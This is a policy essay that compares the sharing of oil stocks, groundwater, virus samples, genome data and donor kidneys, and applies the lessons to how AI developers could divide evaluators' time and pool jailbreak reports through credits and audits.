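The 1979 revolution in Iran tested the treaty. The group's shortfall stayed below 7 percent, so the general trigger did not apply. Sweden said its own loss had passed the threshold and asked the group to apply the formula. The other members preferred informal help, partly because Swedish price controls had encouraged companies to sell their oil elsewhere. Prices more than doubled as companies and governments rushed to fill their tanks, and a formula for dividing oil could not stop that panic.

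Members never used the formula in its first fifty years. In 1984, they agreed to allow joint releases of stocks without waiting for a 7 percent loss. They made such releases in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022, according to The Whistler's *IEA To Release 400 Million Barrels Of Oil Amid Middle East Crisis*.

The sixth and largest release followed the outbreak of war in the Middle East in February 2026. Exports through the Strait of Hormuz, normally about 20 million barrels a day, fell by more than 90 percent. On 11 March, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, about 20 days of the strait's normal traffic. By 7 October, they had released about 325 million barrels and still held about 1.1 billion in public stocks, according to Xinhua's *IEA members support accelerating release of about 100 mln barrels of oil* (2026).

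A government can build up oil stocks in a calm year, mainly for its own protection, and other members can check how much it holds. When it releases them, buyers on the world market decide where the oil goes. Under the formula, by contrast, a government has to give up oil during a shortage at home to help people in other countries, who can't vote for it.

The duty to hold stocks has its own weaknesses. Australia's stocks fell below the required 90 days in 2012 and stayed below for years without a penalty. *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster* (Occhino, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal watchdog called the American reserve ageing and shrinking, and noted that it had no target size. Holding stocks also hasn't removed the temptation for countries to put themselves first. *IEA to accelerate oil reserve release, says 100m barrels still to come* (Geo News, 2026) reports that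 President Trump warned he might ban diesel exports if other large economies did not release more.

### From water and oil to evaluators and chips

Like groundwater, evaluators' time and computing power are easy to measure, since evaluators can record their hours and data centres can meter the use of their chips. An agreement would also need only a few parties. Raymond Basin had about thirty, and there are only a handful of frontier developers and evaluators. Developers could copy West Basin and agree, for example, that each will reserve 1 percent of its computing power for outside tests once companies with 80 percent of frontier computing power have signed.

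Unlike an aquifer, the supply of evaluators has no natural safe yield. Money and training can increase their number, and each new model increases the need for them, so nobody can set a total that will hold for a decade. Evaluators' time is also less uniform than water, because an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on hacking.

Delay is a bigger obstacle. Raymond Basin took seven years to get from the lawsuit to the first court-ordered cuts, and West Basin took more than nine. The parties in neighboring Central Basin learned from both cases and had an interim agreement ten months after going to court. Even ten months is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. Fixed amounts also go out of date, as OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power showed.

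The watermaster's practice of keeping public records would also be hard to copy, because rivals could guess that a launch was near if a developer suddenly booked 30 weeks of testing. A neutral body could keep the bookings confidential and publish them after the release.

The comparison is weakest on what the parties want, because every pumper wanted more water, but a developer that expects poor test results may prefer less testing.

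The oil case suggests starting with reserves. Each developer could keep some computing power and a few trained testers ready for an industry body to call on after a serious incident. Unlike oil, unused computing time and staff hours can't be stored, so the chips and testers would have to do ordinary work that could be interrupted at short notice.

### One hundred evaluator-weeks

Suppose evaluators can offer 100 weeks of work this year, and five developers need 130 in total. One developer, D, is a small company with a dangerous model and little interest in outside testing. An independent panel has divided 100 risk points among the five.

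| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks needed | 40 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Revenue, $ billion | 50 | 30 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Risk points | 30 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 5 |
| Highest bid per week | $300,000 | $250,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |

To compare ways of dividing the weeks, we assume that a developer which gets half the testing it needs has half its risk points covered, and that weeks beyond its needs add nothing.

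| Division | A | B | C | D | E | Risk points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 68 |
| By revenue | 50 | 30 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 66 |
| By risk | 30 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 5 | 80 |
| By auction | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

Equal shares are simple and hard to manipulate, but they give E 10 weeks it can't use. If E passed them to D through an exchange pool like Raymond Basin's, the risk covered would rise from 68 to 78. Letting developers transfer unused weeks could matter almost as much as choosing the right formula.

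Dividing by revenue may appeal to the companies that pay most of the costs, but it gives A more than it needs and D almost nothing. Dividing by past use, as the water users did, could be even worse, because D would get no weeks if it had never invited an evaluator.

In the auction, the four highest bidders take all 100 weeks. If each pays D's losing bid of $50,000 per week, the auction raises $5 million, which could help train more evaluators. Prices also show how scarce evaluators' time is. But a bid measures what testing is worth to the company, and testing D's model might be worth far more to the public than to D.

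Dividing by risk covers the most in this example if the scores are right. If D scored itself and claimed 10 points instead of 30, its share would fall from 30 weeks to 12.5. A company that wanted more testing before a launch might instead exaggerate its risk. The panel would therefore need access to each developer's models and internal results. Even if its score were correct, D could turn the evaluators away unless a contract, membership rule or law required it to let them in.

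## Resources that holders keep back: virus samples, genome data and kidneys

Meters showed West Basin's users how much water each of them pumped, but there is no similar way to see how many jailbreaks a developer has found and withheld. The Frontier Model Forum has not published figures on what its members contribute. Governments with virus samples, laboratories with genome data and hospitals with lists of kidney donors have also been able to withhold what others needed. Other parties have tried offering vaccines in return for virus samples and requiring quick release of genome data as a condition of research grants. For kidneys, economists have proposed a system of credits.

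### Indonesia's refusal

Influenza viruses keep changing, so vaccine makers need recent samples. For about fifty years, countries sent samples to a network of laboratories coordinated by the World Health Organization (WHO), which tracked the viruses and prepared strains for vaccines. Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, explains that no treaty required countries to share samples. They did so out of habit and a common interest in spotting the next pandemic.

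Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it there. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia had given to WHO. WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified samples without the agreement of the countries that supplied them. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave their viruses away and then could not afford the vaccines. In terms of the sharing game, it bore the cost c and received very little of the value v.

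The law did not settle whether Indonesia had to share its virus samples. Revised international health rules, which took effect in June 2007, required countries to give WHO "public health information" about serious outbreaks. The United States argued that this included virus samples, but the term can also be read as covering only facts, not physical material. Indonesia also relied on a biodiversity treaty that recognises each country's rights over its biological resources. Fidler finds this argument unconvincing because the treaty protects resources that a country has looked after, while Indonesia was trying to get rid of the virus.

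Money did not end the dispute quickly either. In March 2007, the United States and Japan promised $18 million to help six developing countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine factories and a stockpile. Indonesia kept withholding samples until that September, when it resumed some sharing, but *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic* warned that the underlying disagreement remained.

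Indonesia openly refused to share virus samples because it wanted to bargain. A government that only wanted to avoid trouble could have sent ordinary samples and kept the unusual ones, and WHO might not have noticed.

### Viruses in exchange for vaccines

In May 2011, WHO's 194 member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It expects countries to share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic but does not legally oblige them to. Companies do have binding duties, because a manufacturer that receives virus material from the network must sign a supply contract with WHO. The standard contract requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two of six commitments.

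| Commitment | What the company promises |
|---|---|
| Donate vaccine | At least 10% of its pandemic vaccine, as it is produced |
| Reserve vaccine | At least 10%, at affordable prices |
| Donate antivirals | A negotiated number of treatments |
| Reserve antivirals | A negotiated number, at affordable prices |
| License its technology | Fair terms and affordable royalties for manufacturers in developing countries |
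| License it free of charge | No royalties for those manufacturers or for WHO |

WHO can negotiate the vaccine share within a range of 5 to 20 percent. Makers of other products, such as test kits, choose one commitment from a similar list. Disputes that talks fail to resolve go to binding arbitration. A company may normally pass the material on only to others that have signed a contract, so a manufacturer can't avoid the terms by getting the virus from a laboratory that already has it.

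Companies that use the network also together pay WHO $28 million a year, according to WHO's *Influenza* (2024). Most of this money goes to countries with weak laboratories and surveillance, so a country that sends samples can benefit before any pandemic begins. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the payments have reached $350 million in total. WHO has signed more than 100 supply contracts, which secure about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. If manufacturers made 2 billion doses in the first year of a pandemic, WHO would be entitled to about 220 million.

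*Equity in the Pandemic Treaty* describes these promised doses as a virtual stockpile, which becomes real only when a pandemic begins. The contracts are untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, and a government could still stop a factory in its territory from exporting doses. WHO's anniversary figures measure what companies have paid and promised, but not how quickly countries send their viruses, which was the original problem.

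The Framework's leverage over companies depends on their need for a physical sample. If a laboratory publishes a virus's genetic sequence, a company may be able to design a vaccine from the data without receiving a sample or signing an agreement. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* also reports doubts about whether WHO has as much bargaining power as its members expected.

A holder can lose its bargaining power if someone else obtains the same resource. In 2016, Brazilian law delayed access to samples of the Zika virus. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that negotiations became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American government scientists could collect it themselves. A developer that tries to trade a secret jailbreak runs the same risk, because a rival's testers may soon find it themselves.

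### The unfinished pandemic annex

WHO's members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed the hardest part, an annex on access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers are to give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they make them, with at least half of that donated. Members still have to settle in the annex who counts as a participating manufacturer and what the companies must sign.

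Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished. Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to one more year. A ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a final text. According to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), three more rounds are due between January and March, and members still hope to finish by May 2027.

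The main dispute is over contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that almost every regional group at the September talks wanted standard contracts with manufacturers. African countries want companies to sign before they see any pathogen data. The European Union opposes such contracts, and its chief negotiator criticised the "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that "there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to".

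Developed countries also want users to be able to read genetic sequences anonymously, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access is quicker and helps researchers who will never sell a product. But if WHO does not know which companies used a sequence, it cannot easily ask them for vaccines. Developers who pool jailbreaks would face the same choice. Anonymous access would spread warnings fastest, but a record of who read them would make it possible to ask for something in return.

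### Buying vaccines together during Covid-19

The Framework did not cover the coronavirus, so governments had to arrange vaccine sharing after the pandemic had begun. In 2020, WHO and two vaccine organisations, Gavi and CEPI, set up COVAX to buy vaccines jointly for rich and poor countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022 and had shipped almost 2 billion when it closed at the end of 2023.

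Rich countries could support COVAX and still buy directly from manufacturers, and most did. By November 2020, high-income countries with about a seventh of the world's population had reserved about half of the doses covered by known deals, which put them ahead of COVAX in the queue. *Better Pandemic Influenza Preparedness through Adjuvant Technology Transfer* notes that rich countries had also reserved vaccine ahead of others in the 2009 influenza pandemic. COVAX also depended heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and in March 2021 India halted most vaccine exports to deal with its own outbreak.

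Rich countries later donated many of their spare doses, but often when the doses were about to expire. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mainly because too little time remained to use them, so a count of doses offered would have overstated how much the donors helped.

COVAX still supplied many countries that had little chance of buying vaccines themselves. Its difficulties support the Framework's approach of getting commitments before a crisis, when a company does not yet know what its doses will be worth. They also show a gap in that approach, because a contract with a manufacturer does not bind the government that controls its exports.

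### Genome data within 24 hours

In February 1996, leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda. They agreed that laboratories would put each assembled stretch of more than 1,000 DNA letters into a public database, preferably within 24 hours, and would not patent this raw data. Under these Bermuda Principles, laboratories gave up months of studying their sequences before competitors could.

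Laboratories followed the principles largely because a few funders paid for the work. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, supported many of the main laboratories and made release a condition of their grants, so a laboratory that withheld its data risked losing its next grant. Funders also knew how much DNA they had paid each laboratory to read, so they could easily tell if one with money for 50 million letters a year had put only 20 million in the database.

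The one-day deadline made selective sharing harder. Working out whether a stretch of DNA contains an important gene takes longer than that, so scientists had to release most sequences before they knew how valuable they were. A laboratory with six months to decide could have published the less valuable sequences and kept the rest.

A funder's condition binds only those it funds. In 1998, the company Celera began sequencing the human genome with private funds. It used the public project's data while restricting access to its own.

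The rule also put data producers at a disadvantage, because another team could download their data and publish the main findings first. Later agreements gave producers some protection. *Access Governance for Biobanks* lists the Fort Lauderdale Agreement of 2003 and the Toronto Statement of 2009 among the policies that set out good practice for funders, scientists and journal editors. Under the Fort Lauderdale Agreement, producers still released data early, but users were asked to let them publish the first overall analysis. The Toronto Statement suggested that producers announce their planned analyses and that other teams normally wait no more than a year. Both relied on professional courtesy, backed by editors and funders who could penalize a team that ignored them.

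### The kidneys that hospitals match at home

Some kidney patients have a relative or friend who would donate a kidney but is not a match. Two such pairs can swap, so each donor gives to the other pair's patient. American hospitals can arrange swaps among their own patients or enter the pairs in a national pool, where more combinations are possible.

*Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) examined every American kidney exchange transplant from 2008 to late 2014, using national transplant records and data from the three largest pools. Hospitals arranged 62 percent of the transplants internally, without using any of these pools. Only 41 percent of the hospitals that performed exchanges used the largest pool, the National Kidney Registry, and those that did still arranged many exchanges outside it.

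The records also show that exchanges within hospitals were more likely than the Registry to give kidneys from donors with blood type O to patients with other blood types. This is usually wasteful, because a type O kidney can go to a patient of any blood type, but a type O patient can accept only a type O kidney. The Registry did this with 6.5 percent of its type O donors, often to help a patient who was very hard to match. Exchanges within hospitals did it with 22.8 percent, and almost none of those patients were especially hard to match.

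A hospital can waste kidneys this way while doing its best for its own patients. Suppose it has two pairs, each with a type A patient and a type O donor who are incompatible for a reason other than blood type. If the hospital swaps the donors, both patients get a kidney. If it enters both pairs in the pool, each patient has an 80 percent chance of a match, so the hospital expects 1.6 transplants for its own patients. But in a simple model, the pool could match each pair with a type O patient whose donor is type A, making four transplants in total. In a more realistic simulation, entering the two pairs adds just under three transplants to the pool's total. By swapping the donors itself, the hospital gets its own patients 0.4 more transplants on average, but patients elsewhere lose more than that.

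Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the fragmented system loses about 500 exchange transplants a year, compared with about 800 that take place. Their cautious estimate is 240, which is still nearly a third of the number performed. The main uncertainty is which patients each hospital had available, because the researchers could see only those who received a kidney. For the larger estimate, they assumed that hospitals' own patients and donors resembled those in the Registry.

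Favoring their own patients is only part of why hospitals keep patient-donor pairs out of national pools. Many small hospitals stayed out even though they were the least likely to find matches at home. Entering a pair requires staff time, tests and fees, while most of the benefit goes to patients and insurers. A transplant is worth about $1.1 million to society, but the hospital receives only $100,000 to $160,000 in revenue. Some hospitals do share on principle. Staff at Cornell's hospital said that supporting a national pool was a main reason for taking part.

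### Credits for what a contribution adds

The pools reward a hospital with the chance that its own patient gets a kidney. Agarwal and colleagues propose basing the reward on how many extra transplants the hospital's contribution makes possible, which can differ greatly from that chance.

| What the hospital enters | Chance of a match now | Extra transplants it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Type O donor willing to give to a stranger | 0.93 | 1.74 |
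| Easy pair, such as a type A patient with a type O donor | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Under their plan, a hospital would earn credits for useful contributions and spend one credit for each kidney its patients received. The hospital with two easy pairs would earn 2.68 credits on average. It would expect to spend 1.6 on those two patients, leaving 1.08 for a hard-to-match patient who might otherwise keep waiting. Entering the pairs would then bring it an average of 2.68 transplants instead of the 2 it can arrange on its own.

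The costs of taking part reduce this advantage. If each entry costs the hospital $10,000 and it values a transplant at $50,000, two entries cost it the equivalent of 0.4 of a transplant. That leaves it with the equivalent of 2.28 transplants, still more than it would get by swapping the donors itself. If each entry cost more than $17,000, it would go back to doing the swap itself.

The pool would award credits only after a transplant took place, so that hospitals could not earn them by listing pairs that nobody could use. It would also have to decide how many credits a hospital may owe. A strict limit gives hospitals more reason to contribute, but it can block a useful transplant.

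Credits would solve only part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that poorly designed rewards prevent between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond to them. Most of the remaining loss arises because hospitals pay costs while other people get the benefits. More generous credits can't fix this, because they can't entitle hospitals to more kidneys than the pool has. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend that insurers and the government pay hospitals' costs.

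Britain, Canada and the Netherlands instead require hospitals to use a single national programme. Such a rule can backfire if it bans internal swaps but can't make hospitals enter their patients. Suppose a hospital can match 30 percent of its pairs internally and the pool can match 50 percent. If the hospital values a transplant at $50,000, it will enter its pairs voluntarily when entering each one costs less than $10,000. Under a ban on internal swaps, it will enter them at a cost of up to $25,000 each. Above that, it will stop arranging exchanges, and the patients it could have matched internally won't get those transplants.

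### Paying developers for revealing jailbreaks

Developers in a jailbreak pool have a similar reason to share old jailbreaks and keep back the revealing ones. Credits could reward the usefulness of reports instead of their number, so that an old jailbreak that works on nobody's model would earn nothing. Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak that also works on five other companies' models. Each of the five gains 10 from the warning, and A loses 9 by sending it. In the earlier two-developer game, where the next round had a weight of 0.8, the threat of lost cooperation was not enough to deter withholding when sharing meant a loss of 9. But if each of the five companies gives A 2 in return, A receives 10 and has an immediate net gain of 1.

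This works even if only A knows what it has kept back. To penalize withholding, someone has to notice that a report is missing, whereas giving credit only requires checking a report that has arrived. Credits are therefore especially suitable for resources that outsiders can't count.

The pool would need a neutral tester to run each jailbreak on every member's model, because a company could avoid paying by claiming that its model had resisted the attack. Members would also have to decide what credits can buy. Every member should receive warnings regardless of credits, as in the contract among four developers, but credits could buy weeks of evaluators' time or lower membership fees. Payment for incident records should not exceed the cost of reporting, so that companies do not profit from accidents.

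Payment in kind, as in the influenza contracts, suits unequal parties. A small developer or an outside researcher could trade a valuable jailbreak for computing power or access to a better test suite. Payment in kind is less suitable for two frontier developers that mainly want each other's secrets, because each can hand over its least useful ones, as the vaccine donors did.

Frontier developers pay for most of their own safety testing, so nobody has the power over them that genome funders had over grantees. Governments could still make reporting a condition of buying AI services, and foundations could attach it to grants for outside research. The 24-hour rule may be easier to copy. Developers could agree to send every jailbreak to a sealed store within a day of a second employee reproducing it, before managers have judged how much it could embarrass the company. Other members would get access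 after a fixed period for repairs. Staff could still delay the second test, so compliance would need some checking.

Rival developers also lose more by disclosing than hospitals do. A hospital that enters an easy pair gives up some staff time and a guaranteed match, but it does not help another hospital take its patients. Suppose revealing a jailbreak would delay company A's launch and cost it 60. If the five other companies would gain only 50 in total, they can't pay A enough to reveal it, even if the public would benefit much more. Someone else would have to pay A, or an auditor would have to find the jailbreak.

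Credits for reporting can lower the penalty needed to deter withholding. If A loses 14 by reporting and an audit catches half of all omissions, the penalty must be at least 28. A credit of 10 reduces A's net loss to 4, so a penalty of 8 is enough. But auditors need good records. Agarwal and colleagues could study exchanges within hospitals because national records cover every transplant, whereas a developer writes its own log of jailbreaks. An overly strict duty to report could also lead a company to look for fewer flaws, much as a ban on internal swaps could lead a hospital to abandon exchanges. An agreement that requires developers to report what they find would therefore also have to require a minimum amount of testing.
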